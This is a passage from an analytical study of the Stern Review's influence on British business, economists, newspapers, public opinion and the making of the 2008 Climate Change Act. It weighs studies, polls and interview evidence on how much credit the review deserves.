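The objection about competitors also divided the business organisations. Richard Lambert, the director general of the CBI, was among the first to welcome the review. He called for a global system of emissions trading and repeated, almost word for word, Stern's central message that if the world acted quickly enough, it would not have to choose between averting climate change and promoting growth. The CBI had long complained about the climate change levy, and ministers were used to a less friendly tone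 from it. But a global trading system would charge steelmakers in Korea as well as in Wales, so Lambert was not asking his members to bear a cost that their rivals could avoid.

Miles Templeman of the Institute of Directors, which represents individual company directors, said British competitiveness would "undoubtedly suffer" without decisive commitments from countries like the United States, China and India. The British Chambers of Commerce, most of whose members are smaller firms, warned about the danger of extra taxes. The two organisations differed from Lambert mainly in emphasis, since all three wanted other countries to pay too.

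Only the Corporate Leaders Group, which brought together 14 large companies under the patronage of the Prince of Wales, saw an advantage in going first. The group welcomed Stern's findings on the economic opportunities of a low-carbon economy, according to *An Interesting Juxtaposition Regarding the Stern Report on Climate Change* (2006). Its chairman, James Smith of Shell UK, hoped that Britain could gain a "first mover advantage" in a huge new market. Nine days after the launch, Smith returned to the Royal Society, where he and the chief executive of easyJet responded to a talk by Stern at a dinner. The Foundation for Science and Technology organised the dinner with money from Defra, the insurance market Lloyd's, the nuclear company Areva and others. Smith's group had already written to Blair in 2005 to ask for tougher long-term policies, arguing that companies could not invest without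 them.

A year later the CBI had moved further than the others. In 2007 it set up a climate change task force of chief executives, led by Ben Verwaayen of BT. The task force reported in November that Britain could meet its 2050 target at a manageable cost but was likely to miss its 2020 target unless government and business moved faster. This was a substantial commitment for the country's main employers' group. The review probably helped, since the task force shared its view that early action is affordable. However, Lambert had become director general only in July 2006, and the change of leadership could have altered the CBI's tone regardless of the review. The Chambers of Commerce had hardly moved. In August 2007 they complained that small and medium-sized firms accounted for half of business energy use and that ministers had offered these firms no help in meeting the targets in the Climate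 Change Bill.

Several individual companies gave more specific accounts when Talanoa (2007) asked them, for the review's first anniversary, what difference it had made. The resulting article, *Stern revisited*, opens by calling the review a "eureka moment" for British business, but only one of the companies comes close to describing one.

Alex Cole, director of corporate responsibility at the confectionery and drinks maker Cadbury Schweppes, said that its board and executives had used the review to show that inaction might cost more than action. She thought it was the first time someone had examined climate change as rigorously as companies examine other business trends. Cadbury designed its environmental programme with the review in mind and promised to halve its net carbon emissions by 2020, however much the business grew. It expected to grow by 4% to 6% a year, and most companies preferred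 targets that rose with their sales. This account comes about as close as the evidence on business does to tracing an effect of the review, because a named official describes who used it, for what purpose, and what the company then did. But the review gave new arguments to people who were evidently already receptive. In September 2006, a month before it was published, the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects companies' emissions data for investors, had ranked Cadbury best for its reporting on climate change.

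Mike Barry, head of corporate responsibility at the retailer Marks & Spencer, listed the Stern review alongside Hurricane Katrina and Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which had got customers interested. Customers mattered more to a shop than economics did, and he guessed that the review had meant more to firms that invest over thirty years or longer. Louella Eastman, director of corporate social responsibility at the insurer Aviva, which might seem to be such a firm, said the review had "strengthened our resolve" but would not say that it had changed the company's attitude. Insurers had less to learn than most firms. According to Insurance Journal, the big reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re already employed scientists full-time to study climate change.

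All these witnesses ran environmental programmes, so they had good reason to praise a report that made their work look important. The lukewarm answers from Marks & Spencer and Aviva are therefore more convincing than the warm one from Cadbury. Smaller companies lagged behind. Of the firms ranked between 101st and 350th in size on the London stock market, only 36% replied to the Carbon Disclosure Project in 2006, and just 16% of those gave figures for their emissions. Simon Thomas of the research firm Trucost saw rapid change over the following year, though he did not attribute it to Stern alone. Two years earlier, he said, companies had refused to discuss their emissions because they thought them immaterial.

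### The economists divide

Economists were the only group that read the review closely, and they criticised it most harshly. Supporters and critics agreed that Stern had departed from the majority view. Ackerman (2007), in *Debating Climate Economics*, a defence written for Friends of the Earth, begins by asking how such an established economist could have strayed so far from it. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, describes the majority as favouring modest emissions cuts at first and considerably tighter ones later. Stern wanted cuts of about 3% a year, starting almost immediately.

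Most of the argument was about the discount rate, the percentage by which economists mark down a future loss for each year of delay. Stern's came to 1.4%, while Weitzman guessed that most economists would accept about 6%. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, found that the case for drastic immediate action no longer held at a rate closer to those in financial markets. In Weitzman's simplified calculation, spending 1% of GDP now to prevent a 5% loss in a century brings benefits worth four and a half times the cost on Stern's assumptions, but only about a tenth of the cost on conventional ones.

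Economists also criticised how Stern's team had handled the evidence. Tol (2006) was surprised that the review's numbers fell so far outside the range of the research it reviewed. He thought the team had counted some risks twice and had assumed that people would remain equally vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more, and he called this "substandard analysis". On BBC radio he said he would probably fail a master's student who handed it in. Weitzman found that the review consistently leaned towards low estimates of the cost of cutting emissions and high estimates of the cost of not cutting them. Partha Dasgupta of Cambridge, another respondent at the Royal Society dinner, admired the review's scope but thought it gave too little weight to inequality between rich and poor.

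The most hostile response came from the group around David Henderson, in two papers published in *World Economics* that December. Ian Byatt, a former water regulator, wrote the economic paper with nine others, including Lawson and Skidelsky from the Lords committee. They called the review "deeply flawed". The other paper, by Carter and colleagues, disputed the climate science. Pairing the papers was Henderson's idea, and it was probably a tactical mistake. Byatt's group agreed on some points with Nordhaus and Weitzman, neither of whom doubted that greenhouse gases were warming the planet. By publishing alongside people who did doubt it, Byatt's group made it easy to dismiss both papers.

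Stern's team called the position of Carter's group "distinctly partisan, and increasingly untenable", according to the journal's summary of their final rejoinder (World Economics, *Chris Taylor*). The rejoinder's title, "Right for the Right Reasons" (Dietz, Anderson and colleagues, 2007), played on Weitzman's verdict that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. The team was more accommodating on the economics. Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007) denied that they had counted risks twice but conceded that one could reasonably give inequality more weight than the review did. They added that anyone who did so should also want far more redistribution from rich to poor today, which few of their critics were proposing.

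Gilman writes in *Stern Review*, an encyclopedia entry, that economists were roughly evenly divided and that opinion split along political lines, with conservatives and libertarians against the review and liberals for it. This describes Lawson's side well enough, but it describes Nordhaus and Weitzman poorly. Nordhaus had served in Jimmy Carter's White House and wanted a carbon tax, and Weitzman thought that spending to slow global warming might make sense as insurance against a small chance of catastrophe.

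### Was it advocacy?

Nordhaus thought the review was best read as a document "political in nature" whose purpose was advocacy. Stern rejected the label and insisted in his 2009 book *The Global Deal* that he was not a campaigner.

The launch supports Nordhaus, because a research institute would not usually issue a file of praise with a disputed finding and forbid questions. Weitzman's observation that the assumptions lean one way supports him too, because honest errors should fall on both sides. So does the timing of the tests of how far the results depended on the assumptions, which Stern's team added in a postscript after the headline figures had been reported around the world. The team thought these tests showed that the results were robust, but Weitzman found the tests half-hearted and thought they showed the opposite.

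In Stern's defence, he stated his assumptions openly enough for other economists to criticise them in detail within weeks, and he argued with his critics in print and in person. Ministers had asked him to review a policy problem, which meant recommending something, and any recommendation in a finance ministry's report is political in some sense. Weitzman made a narrower, fairer criticism. He thought Stern deserved credit for raising public awareness but some discredit for giving readers the impression that standard economics firmly supported his conclusions, when they depended on assumptions that most economists would have rejected. A minister who read only the summary could easily have got that impression.

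### Why the criticism made so little difference

The critiques had little effect on party leaders partly because they came late. Blair, Brown and the opposition parties endorsed the review on 30 October 2006. Henderson's group published in December, and Nordhaus's and Weitzman's articles appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in September 2007, six months after the government had issued its draft Climate Change Bill. To act on them, a party leader would have had to withdraw an endorsement over a dispute that few voters could follow.

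No party leader had a reason to argue that Stern had exaggerated. Cameron, as Labour's opponent, was the most likely to do so, but he had spent the year persuading voters that his party cared about the environment. In December 2006 his own policy group on the quality of life complained that Stern was too optimistic. BBC News' *Cameron climate policy 'too soft'* (2006) quotes the MP Nick Hurd, who wrote the group's criticism and feared that Stern was offering "an insurance policy that will not cover the risk". Hurd's group wanted to limit warming to 2°C and cut emissions by 80%. Because some critics called the review alarmist and others called it complacent, a minister could present it as a sensible middle position.

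The serious academic critics disagreed with Stern about how strongly and how soon governments should act, but they did not deny that governments should act. The disagreement matters a great deal for setting a tax, but a politician who wanted a justification for acting could find one in Weitzman as well as in Stern.

Economists' criticism probably did the review little political harm mainly because British policy did not depend on the numbers they disputed. The Royal Commission had not used a discount rate to arrive at the 60% target, so disputes over the rate could not undermine it. If Brown had set a carbon tax at Stern's estimate of $85 a tonne, motorists and steelmakers would have had reason to cite Nordhaus's objections, and the Treasury would have had to defend the figure in detail. Ministers accepted the review's general message that delay costs more than action, but did not adopt its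 prices. The review therefore had less effect on policy than its reputation suggests.

Even hostile politicians recognised that the criticism had achieved little. In November 2012 Peter Lilley, a former Conservative cabinet minister, told the Commons that Stern's "discredited report" still formed the rationale for the government's energy policy, by then set by a Conservative-led coalition. LSE wrote to him disputing his account of Stern's calculations (LSE, 2012).

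### The argument at twenty

The review's twentieth anniversary, in October 2026, revived the dispute, now with two decades of data to draw on. The energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, gave the keynote at an LSE event marking the anniversary, which showed that the review still had official standing. In *The Guardian*, Fiona Harvey wrote that Stern's analysis had proved sound and that, if anything, he had underestimated the danger.

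Roger Pielke Jr, an American political scientist who has criticised the review since 2007, replied that it had badly overestimated losses from extreme weather. Stern's team had taken a trend from a paper that Pielke had commissioned for a workshop, and assumed that losses would grow faster and faster. On his calculation, their projection implied $7.0 trillion of weather losses between 2006 and 2025, whereas the insurer Munich Re recorded $4.3 trillion. Losses exceeded the projection in only one of the twenty years. The paper's lead author, Robert Muir-Wood, had complained in 2010 that Stern had gone far beyond what the evidence allowed. Pielke still thinks the review had real influence, though he considers it undeserved. In *Bad Science, Big Consequences*, another of his 2026 articles, he calls the review a "keystone document" that reshaped how people discussed climate change.

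Stern defends the review with other evidence and does not mention disaster losses. In April he told El País (*Nicholas Stern, economista*, 2026) that his conclusions were more robust than in 2006, because clean technology had become cheaper and temperatures were rising faster than he had expected. In an anniversary article for *Prospect*, he wrote that the review "has stood the test of time". He now thinks that 2°C to 2.5°C of warming could set off tipping points, such as the collapse of the Amazon forest, that scientists in 2006 expected only at 3.5°C or more.

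Pielke appears to be right about the projection he tested, but it was a small part of the review's case. The review projected that extreme weather would cost between 0.5% and 1% of world GDP by the middle of the century, out of total damage equivalent to at least 5%. William Cline, an economist who supported the review, pointed out in 2007 that more than 90% of the damage in its calculations falls after the year 2200. Twenty years of insurance and temperature records cannot confirm or refute such an estimate. Stern himself has lost some faith in such figures. He writes in the *Prospect* article that the possible catastrophes are now so severe that putting a percentage of GDP on them "seems spurious".

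## What newspaper coverage and opinion polls show

British newspapers published several times as many articles about climate change in 2007 as in 2001, and their editorials used more economic arguments. In polls, however, about one person in ten called the environment one of the country's most important issues in 2006, and the share rarely rose above that over the next five years. If the Stern Review changed minds, the evidence is clearer in the editorials of a few broadsheets than in the polls.

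### How much the papers wrote

The standard source for article counts is the Media and Climate Change Observatory, a group led by Maxwell Boykoff at the University of Colorado. Its British series, *United Kingdom Newspaper Coverage of Climate Change or Global Warming, 2000-2019* (2019), gives monthly counts. Majid (2021) reports in *Press coverage of climate change analysed by country* that coverage in the group's worldwide data rises around major events and peaked in 2009, the year of the Copenhagen climate summit.

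*Telling One Story, or Many?* (2019), a study of editorials, counted articles containing "climate change", "global warming" or "greenhouse effect" in five British papers: *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Times*, *The Daily Telegraph* and the *Daily Mail*. There were 1,551 in 2001, 8,660 in 2007 and 9,886 in 2015. The 2007 figure is calculated by subtracting the other two from the study's three-year total of 20,097.

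Newspapers published 5.6 times as many articles in 2007 (8,660) as in 2001 (1,551), but steady growth of about 33% a year would have produced the same increase without the Stern Review. At that rate, the papers would have published about 6,500 articles in 2006 and about 2,160 more than that in 2007. Monthly counts can date the rise more closely, but even a sharp peak in the autumn of 2006 would prove little, because newspapers write about a 700-page report when a prime minister launches it. To credit the review with more than that launch coverage, one would have to show that coverage stayed higher afterwards than it would have been without the review.

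That is hard to do because the following months were full of other climate news:

- **September 2006:** Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in British cinemas.
- **October 2006:** Cameron called for binding emissions targets shortly before the launch.
- **November 2006:** The UN held its annual climate conference, and ministers included a climate bill in their programme for the new session of Parliament.
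- **February 2007:** The IPCC published the first part of its fourth assessment.
- **March 2007:** Ministers published the draft Climate Change Bill, the Conservatives floated a tax on frequent flying, and Channel 4 broadcast *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a documentary attacking the science.
- **Summer 2007:** G8 leaders discussed climate change in Germany, the Live Earth concerts took place, and heavy rain flooded large parts of Britain.
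- **December 2007:** Governments met in Bali to start work on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol.

*The Guardian*'s editorials give some idea of which of these prompted journalists to write. The study lists 23 from 2007. Two of the headlines mention the G8 summit, two mention the Bali conference, and others mention Live Earth, the Climate Change Bill and the Conservatives, but none mentions Stern. By 2007 the review was no longer news, though the editorials may still have used its arguments.

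### What the editorials argued

Editorials are more useful than article counts here, because they state the paper's official opinion and newspaper editors are among the elites whom Stern supposedly persuaded. The researchers behind *Telling One Story, or Many?* coded 173 of them from 2001, 2007 and 2015. They included every staff editorial mainly about climate change, except that they took only one in three of *The Independent*'s from 2007, because it had published so many. Using 57 codes for arguments, metaphors and judgements, they looked for four "stories":

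| Story | Basic argument |
|---|---|
| Lukewarmer | Warming is real but no emergency; adapt and get richer |
| Ecoactivist | Catastrophe is coming unless people consume less |
| Smart growth reformer | Climate change is an economic problem; carbon prices and markets can solve it |
| Ecomodernist | Governments should invest in new technology, including nuclear power |

An editorial could contain more than one. An outside researcher recoded 18 of the editorials, and agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.906, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

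In 2001 the papers divided along party lines. All of *The Guardian*'s editorials and 73% of *The Independent*'s contained the ecoactivist story, and 89% of those in *The Times* contained the lukewarmer one. By 2007, the smart growth story was the most common in *The Times*, appearing in 58% of its editorials. The claim that climate change is an economic problem appeared in around 40% of editorials in each of *The Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Independent*. *The Times* also accepted the science that year, arguing that the planet deserved "the benefit of the doubt". The *Mail* and the *Telegraph* remained mostly lukewarmer throughout.

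The researchers link the economic turn to Stern, and the papers were making similar arguments within about a year of his review, but the evidence for the link is weaker than it looks. The team had no editorials from between 2001 and 2007, so the change could have come at any point in those years, such as when the EU's carbon market opened in 2005. They also cited the Stern Review when they defined the smart growth story, so any editorial in favour of carbon pricing counts as resembling Stern, wherever the writer got the idea. *The Independent* had already argued for a carbon tax in June 2001. One of the *Mail* editorials in this category, from March 2007, made a favourable comment about the Conservatives' proposed tax on flights.

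Two studies for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, are much better timed. The first, *Warm Words* (Ereaut and Segnit, 2006), covered three months in late 2005 and early 2006. Ereaut and Segnit examined about 600 newspaper and magazine articles, along with advertisements, broadcasts and websites. They sorted the language by interpretation into "repertoires", or habitual ways of talking about the subject, and did not count how often each one appeared. The two dominant repertoires were alarmism, which treated climate change as too enormous for anyone to do anything about (they called it "climate porn"), and advice about small actions such as turning down the heating. They found the debate as a whole "confusing, contradictory and chaotic".

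The same pair repeated the exercise between March and July 2007, covering over a thousand items. According to IPPR's *Warm Words II* (2007), the chaos had given way to a consensus that climate change was real and that people had contributed to it. Alarm had become more sober, with more numbers and less talk of apocalypse. The argument that action would cost more than it was worth had become more marginal, a change the summary attributes to both the IPCC and the Stern Review.

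These two studies are the closest thing to a direct before-and-after test of Stern's message, and the result is mildly favourable to him. The argument he set out to refute became less common, but it had been a minor one to begin with, and the IPCC's report also came out between the studies. Small actions, not economics, were now the most common repertoire. Ereaut and Segnit also found a new repertoire, "reluctant belief", among people who disliked being told to save energy but conceded that climate change was happening. Their stated reason was that the overwhelming majority of scientists could not be wrong. This suggests that some of those who reluctantly accepted climate change in 2007 were deferring to scientists rather than to Stern.

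The popular press changed less. Boykoff and Mansfield (2008), in *'Ye Olde Hot Aire'*, examined four tabloids and their Sunday editions from 2000 to 2006. They found no consistent increase in accurate coverage of the human contribution to warming, unlike in the broadsheets. Their interviews with journalists and editors suggested that a lack of specialist reporters might explain this. Since the study ends in December 2006, it could cover only the first two months of any Stern effect.

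The agreement of 2007 did not last in the broadsheets or elsewhere. *Climate skepticism in British newspapers, 2007-2011* analysed more than 3,200 articles and found that sceptical voices had become markedly more common in every paper by 2009 and 2010. In *How UK newspapers changed their minds about climate change*, Gabbatiss, Hayes and colleagues counted five editorials against climate action and one in favour in right-leaning papers in 2011, compared with seven against and 65 in favour ten years later. Opinion had swung back by 2025, when national newspapers published 98 editorials opposing climate action and 46 supporting it, according to Press Gazette's *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025*.

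Those 98 editorials objected to climate policies, but none denied that the climate was changing. Gabbatiss and colleagues had already found that cost was the most common complaint in hostile editorials between 2011 and 2021, and that outright scepticism about the science had disappeared from them after 2018. The newspapers eventually accepted the science but continued to dispute the economic case for action, which Stern is supposed to have settled.

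### What the public said

Every month the polling company Ipsos MORI surveys about 1,000 British adults and asks them to name the most important issues facing the country. It does not offer a list, so people mention only what is already on their minds.

| Period | Share naming pollution or the environment |
|---|---|
| January to December 2006 | 8% to 11%, depending on age and sex |
| Late 2006, after the review | About 10% |
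| 2011 | 3% |
| November 2021 | 40% |

The first row comes from Ipsos' *Political Commentary*, which pools the answers of 10,892 people. Ten of the twelve months came before the review, so the figure mostly reflects opinion before it was published. In every group, immigration, crime, defence, health and education scored far higher. The second row is from Ipsos MORI's *Review of 2006* (2006), published that December. It credits Stern with pushing climate change to the top of the political and media agendas "for the moment", but adds that there was still little public pressure on the government to act.

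The polls could have missed a small effect. In a poll of 1,000 people where about 10% choose an issue, sampling error alone is roughly two points either way, so a monthly poll cannot reliably detect a rise of one or two points. There could also have been a larger rise that soon faded. Ipsos MORI's *Tree Huggers or Gas Guzzlers*, which gives the 2011 figure, notes that the environment had "rarely" scored above 10% in fifteen years. That is consistent with some months above 10% in 2007, but not with a lasting change.

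The later decline is weak evidence against Stern. In September 2008, 55% of people named the economy as an important issue, 14 points more than a month earlier and the highest since the series began in 1974, according to Ipsos' *Issues Index*. A banking crisis would probably have displaced the environment as a concern however persuasive the review was. Events can shift the answers considerably. In Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index November 2021* (2021), 40% named the environment in interviews held during the Glasgow climate summit, though by then the category explicitly included climate change.

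Other questions showed more concern about the environment. When Ipsos MORI asked about the most serious threats to the future wellbeing of the world, 36% said global warming and 21% terrorism. The proportion who felt they knew at least a fair amount about climate change rose from 59% in 2004 to 69% in 2006. Faunalytics' *2007 Survey Of Public Attitudes And Behaviors Toward The Environment* lists the environment among the top four issues that people in Defra's 2007 survey wanted the government to deal with, after crime, health and education. But about a quarter of respondents agreed that the environment was a low priority compared with a lot of other things in their lives (Defra's release, reproduced by Faunalytics, 2015). Many people evidently saw climate change as a grave problem for the world but not as a problem for British politics.

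Concern was also rising in countries that had no Stern Review. Gallup asked Americans what would be the most important problem facing their country in 25 years' time. In March 2006, 8% said the environment, and a year later 14% did, more than gave any other answer. Global warming had already risen from well down a list of ten environmental problems in 2003 to the top of it in 2006, in surveys of Americans described by the MIT Energy Research Council. In Canada, the environment became the public's top priority for the first time since July 1990, according to Ipsos' *Environment Tops The List Of Priorities For Canadians*. Ipsos began its interviews on 31 October 2006, the day after Blair launched the review in London, which was far too soon for the review to have had much influence on the results.

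The poll questions differ, so subtracting the American rise from the British one would not isolate Stern's effect. But the comparison makes it likely that some of the interest in Britain would have come anyway, since Gore's film and the IPCC's findings reached all three countries.

### Voters and their leaders

These polls did not cover the people Stern is usually said to have convinced. Ipsos MORI did survey MPs in June and July 2006, for the Nuclear Industry Association. Three in five supported replacing nuclear power stations as they closed, although only 44% had a favourable view of nuclear energy. This suggests some MPs would accept an energy source they did not view favourably, perhaps for the sake of the climate, but the survey took place before the review and the reported questions were about nuclear power. Pollsters could have tested the review's influence by asking MPs or company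 directors, before and after October 2006, whether cutting emissions would cost less than waiting, but nobody appears to have published such a survey.

The company's analysts doubted that the politicians had been converted. They thought the argument over Cameron's environmentalism showed that the political class still treated the environment as a "niche issue", useful for scoring points. This was an opinion rather than a finding, but the analysts studied politics for a living and wrote this within two months of the review.

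Stern could have influenced elites even if public pressure was weak. If voters were not demanding action, ministers and opposition leaders must have had another reason to promise it, and a persuasive economic argument could have been one. Cameron does not seem to have been following his own supporters, since only 23% of Conservatives strongly agreed that Britain could make a real difference in stopping climate change, compared with 40% of Labour supporters and 35% of Liberal Democrats.

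However, those figures may also help explain why a Conservative leader looking for new voters would talk about the climate. A quarter of the public said that protecting the natural environment would be an important factor in how they voted. A minority that large fits *The Spectator*'s suspicion that the contest for marginal seats mattered as much as economics.

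## What interviews and policy studies say about the Climate Change Act

Although ministers put a climate bill in their programme sixteen days after the Stern Review was published, researchers who interviewed the people involved mostly attribute the Climate Change Act to the campaign for a bill and to competition between the parties. Campaigners had drafted a bill before Brown commissioned the review, and David Miliband had promised legislation more than two weeks before its publication. Stern more plausibly helped by making it harder to object to the cost of cutting emissions.

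### How the Act came about

The idea for the Climate Change Act came from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, trace it to a conversation between two campaigners in a stairwell at the group's London office in late 2004. (Neil Carter is a political scientist, not the Carter who disputed the review's climate science.) One of the two, Bryony Worthington, had been tracking Britain's emissions and had noticed that they stopped falling in about 1997 and had only fluctuated since, while the government kept publishing strategies for cutting them.

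Worthington thought the targets were partly to blame, because a target for a single year doesn't limit emissions in the years before it. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units a year and promise to reach 80 in ten years. One cuts 2 units every year and emits 890 over the decade. The other does nothing for nine years, drops to 80 in the tenth and emits 980. Both hit the target, but the second has put 10% more into the atmosphere. Worthington therefore wanted a series of carbon budgets running to 2050, each limiting total emissions over five years. She borrowed the format from the Kyoto Protocol.

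Martyn Williams of Friends of the Earth wrote a two-page draft bill in early 2005. It required emissions cuts every year, annual reports to Parliament, and deductions from ministers' pay if they repeatedly failed to make the cuts. Other environmental groups held back at first, and Greenpeace rejected the idea. Three MPs, one from each main party, presented the bill to Parliament that April. In May, Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign fronted by Radiohead's Thom Yorke, to demand a law that would cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% a year. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, said such a law wasn't needed.

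The campaign's main tool was an early day motion, a kind of petition that MPs sign to show support. Supporters sent their MPs postcards asking them to sign, and the organisers found that about 200 cards were usually enough to persuade an MP. More than 200 MPs had signed by 13 July 2005, six days before Brown announced the Stern Review. In the end 412 signed, nearly two-thirds of the House of Commons.

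Miliband replaced Beckett in May 2006. He was not keen on a climate bill at first and toyed with the idea of personal carbon budgets. Then, on 1 September, Cameron shared a platform with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea," Miliband said in private. Within six weeks he told Parliament that the government would legislate, without committing to a particular form of law. His statement on the day the review was launched therefore added a statutory target and a carbon committee to a promise he had already made.

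| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 April 2005 | Three MPs present the Friends of the Earth bill |
| 25 May 2005 | The Big Ask campaign opens |
| 19 July 2005 | Brown announces the Stern Review |
| 1 September 2006 | Cameron and the Liberal Democrats back a bill |
| Mid-October 2006 | Miliband promises legislation |
| **30 October 2006** | **Stern publishes his review** |
| 15 November 2006 | Ministers include a climate bill in the Queen's Speech, their programme for the new session |
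| 13 March 2007 | Ministers publish a draft bill with a 60% target |
| October 2008 | Ministers raise the target to 80% |
| 28 October 2008 | The Commons passes the bill by 463 votes to 3 |
| 26 November 2008 | The bill receives royal assent and becomes law |

Friends of the Earth welcomed the draft bill but wanted an 80% target, the inclusion of aviation and shipping, and a legal limit on each year's emissions. Carter and Childs judge that the group won the first two demands. Miliband called annual limits "silly" because one cold winter could push emissions over them. Worthington, whom he had by then recruited to help draft the bill, also thought annual limits were a distraction from her original idea.

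The change from 60% to 80% took more than a year. In September 2007 Brown, by then prime minister, asked the new Committee on Climate Change, the independent body the bill would establish, whether 60% was enough. The following June more than 80 Labour MPs called for 80%. Bassi, Ward and Zenghelis (2013) explain in *The Climate Change Act* that the committee recommended 80% because it was consistent with reducing the world's emissions to around 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2050, the level needed to limit warming to about 2°C. The committee started from a limit on warming and worked backwards, much as the Royal Commission had started from a limit on carbon dioxide in 2000. Ed Miliband, David's brother and the first head of the new Department of Energy and Climate Change, accepted its advice in October 2008. The new target covered all the main greenhouse gases, whereas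 the old one had covered only carbon dioxide.

Only three MPs voted against the bill. *Making policy stick* (Ilott, Randall and colleagues, 2016) gives the number as five, probably because it includes the two tellers who counted the votes for the losing side.

The Act requires governments to set five-year carbon budgets about twelve years in advance, and the committee recommends their size and reports on progress every year. Ministers may reject its advice but have to explain why. Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan, in *10 years of the UK Climate Change Act*, point out that the Act has no formal penalty for a government that fails. It relies on embarrassment and the threat of a court challenge.

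### The policy streams model

Several of the researchers use a model devised by John Kingdon, an American political scientist, to explain why governments suddenly act on problems they have long neglected. He pictured three "streams" that mostly flow separately:

- **Problems** are conditions that people come to think the government should deal with. Worsening statistics, dramatic events and the visible failure of existing policies all draw attention to them.
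- **Policies** are the solutions that specialists, officials and campaigners have ready, sometimes years before any minister wants one.
- **Politics** covers the public mood, elections, pressure campaigns and changes of leader.

Kingdon argued that major change becomes possible when a recognised problem, an available solution and a political opening coincide. He called this a policy window. Windows usually close within months, so someone has to connect the three before then by persuading politicians that a particular solution fits both the problem and their own interests. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs.

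Carter and Jacobs apply the model to Britain in *Explaining Radical Policy Change*. The problem was that emissions had stopped falling, and in March 2006 the government admitted it would miss its 2010 target. The solution was the draft bill, and the opening was Cameron's search for a new image for his party. Friends of the Earth was the main entrepreneur. They count the Stern Review as one of three events that focused attention on the problem, along with the Gleneagles summit and Al Gore's film. Newspaper coverage rose from mid-2005, with large spikes around the summit and after the review, and reached an initial peak in early 2007, when the IPCC reported.

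Carter and Jacobs give Stern a larger part in the second half of their article, where they use another model, punctuated equilibrium. In this model, policy stays much the same as long as a few institutions control it and agree on how to describe the issue. If the description or the institutions change, policy can change quickly. They argue that people had seen climate change as almost entirely an environmental matter, and that the review changed this description by making it an economic one.

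Using the same evidence, the two researchers thus give Stern a modest role under one model and an important one under the other. The streams model is useful as a checklist of what had to be in place, but it is poor at measuring how much each thing mattered. Three events drew attention to the problem, and the model cannot show whether two would have been enough.

### Whom the insiders credit

Lorenzoni and Benson (2014), in *Radical institutional change in environmental governance*, combined the streams model with a theory about how arguments change institutions. They checked documents against interviews with people who had been involved. Manchester Climate Monthly's *Looting the Ivory Tower* (2016) sums up their explanation as social movements, "idea-mongers" and politicians. Lorenzoni and Benson also found that companies responded to talk of business opportunities, policymakers to the chance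 to correct earlier failures, and civil society groups to moral urgency.

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how ministers and civil servants work, instead held a reunion of people who had made the Act. It did the same for five other successful policies, including the minimum wage and the smoking ban. Rutter and Marshall, who drew lessons from the reunions, give Stern more credit than most other researchers do.

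| Study | Evidence | Main explanation | Role of the Stern Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Jacobs | Documents; interviews with ministers, advisers, officials and campaigners (number not stated) | Party competition, with Friends of the Earth supplying the solution | Made climate change an economic issue |
| Carter and Childs | Internal campaign reports; interviews with the campaign team; about 20 with others involved in climate policy | Friends of the Earth, helped greatly by Cameron | Added an economic argument late in the campaign |
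| Rutter and Marshall | Reunion of participants | Several, including lessons from past failure and strong individual leadership | Changed attitudes in departments, above all the Treasury |
| Ilott and colleagues | 20 interviews, spread over four policies | Party competition | Absent from their account of the Act |
| Fankhauser and colleagues | 33 interviews | Agreement across the parties | An important milestone before the Act |

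Two other studies are less useful for explaining the Act's origins. In 2007, before Parliament passed the Act, Jordan and Lorenzoni asked whether the review was a decisive turning point or another missed opportunity. They concluded that Blair's successor would find it enormously tricky to connect action at home with action abroad. In *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) used interviews to study the Act's effects. Their respondents thought it had made policy better informed and more forward-looking, but they disagreed about how well it protected against backsliding.

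Party competition is the explanation with the broadest support. Everyone whom Carter and Jacobs interviewed called "the Cameron effect" critical. Much as the columnist Steve Richards had suggested at the time, Cameron's support removed the risk of a Conservative attack, and Miliband could then persuade sceptical colleagues, including Blair, whom one interviewee remembered as reluctant. Carter and Jacobs doubt that the parties were trying to win large numbers of voters, since few people named the environment as a major issue. They think the parties were responding to campaigners and worrying about their image.

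The campaigners' role is also well documented. Miliband publicly acknowledged Friends of the Earth on the day of the Queen's Speech, and the people at the reunion agreed that the group had been crucial. For the Act's tenth anniversary, the Energy Institute, a professional body, collected the recollections of ten people who had held senior positions in 2008. Bennett, who had run the Corporate Leaders Group, credited "the people", as represented by civil society, but by then he was chief executive of Friends of the Earth, which makes his answer less surprising. Virley, a senior energy official in 2008, put the growing scientific evidence first in his list of reasons. The order of one official's list proves little, but it does not suggest that Whitehall listened only to economists.

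According to Carter and Jacobs, ministers did more than respond to pressure. In December 2005 Brown invited environmental groups to Downing Street and urged them to build a mass campaign like Make Poverty History, so that the government could justify doing more. Blair encouraged business leaders to write him a public letter demanding action. In June 2006 Miliband persuaded Brown to accept the largest emissions cut under discussion for the next phase of the EU carbon market, although the Treasury had wanted the smallest. If this is right, ministers helped to organise the pressure they later gave in to, and Brown may have seen the review as another way to build support for policies he already wanted.

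However, almost everyone who has studied the Act closely had some connection with it. Michael Jacobs was Brown's special adviser on climate change from 2004 to 2010, Mike Childs helped to organise the Big Ask, and Jill Rutter had been a director at Defra. Fankhauser, Averchenkova and Finnegan all worked at the LSE institute that Stern chairs, and Fankhauser had also sat on the Committee on Climate Change. The account of the Downing Street meeting relies on interviews with unnamed special advisers. The findings to trust most are therefore those that go against the researchers' own side. Jacobs credits the Conservative leader, whom Brown was trying to beat. The LSE team does not include Stern's review among the five things it says made the Act possible: domestic momentum, international momentum, a supportive opposition, an ambitious minister, and active campaigners and businesses.

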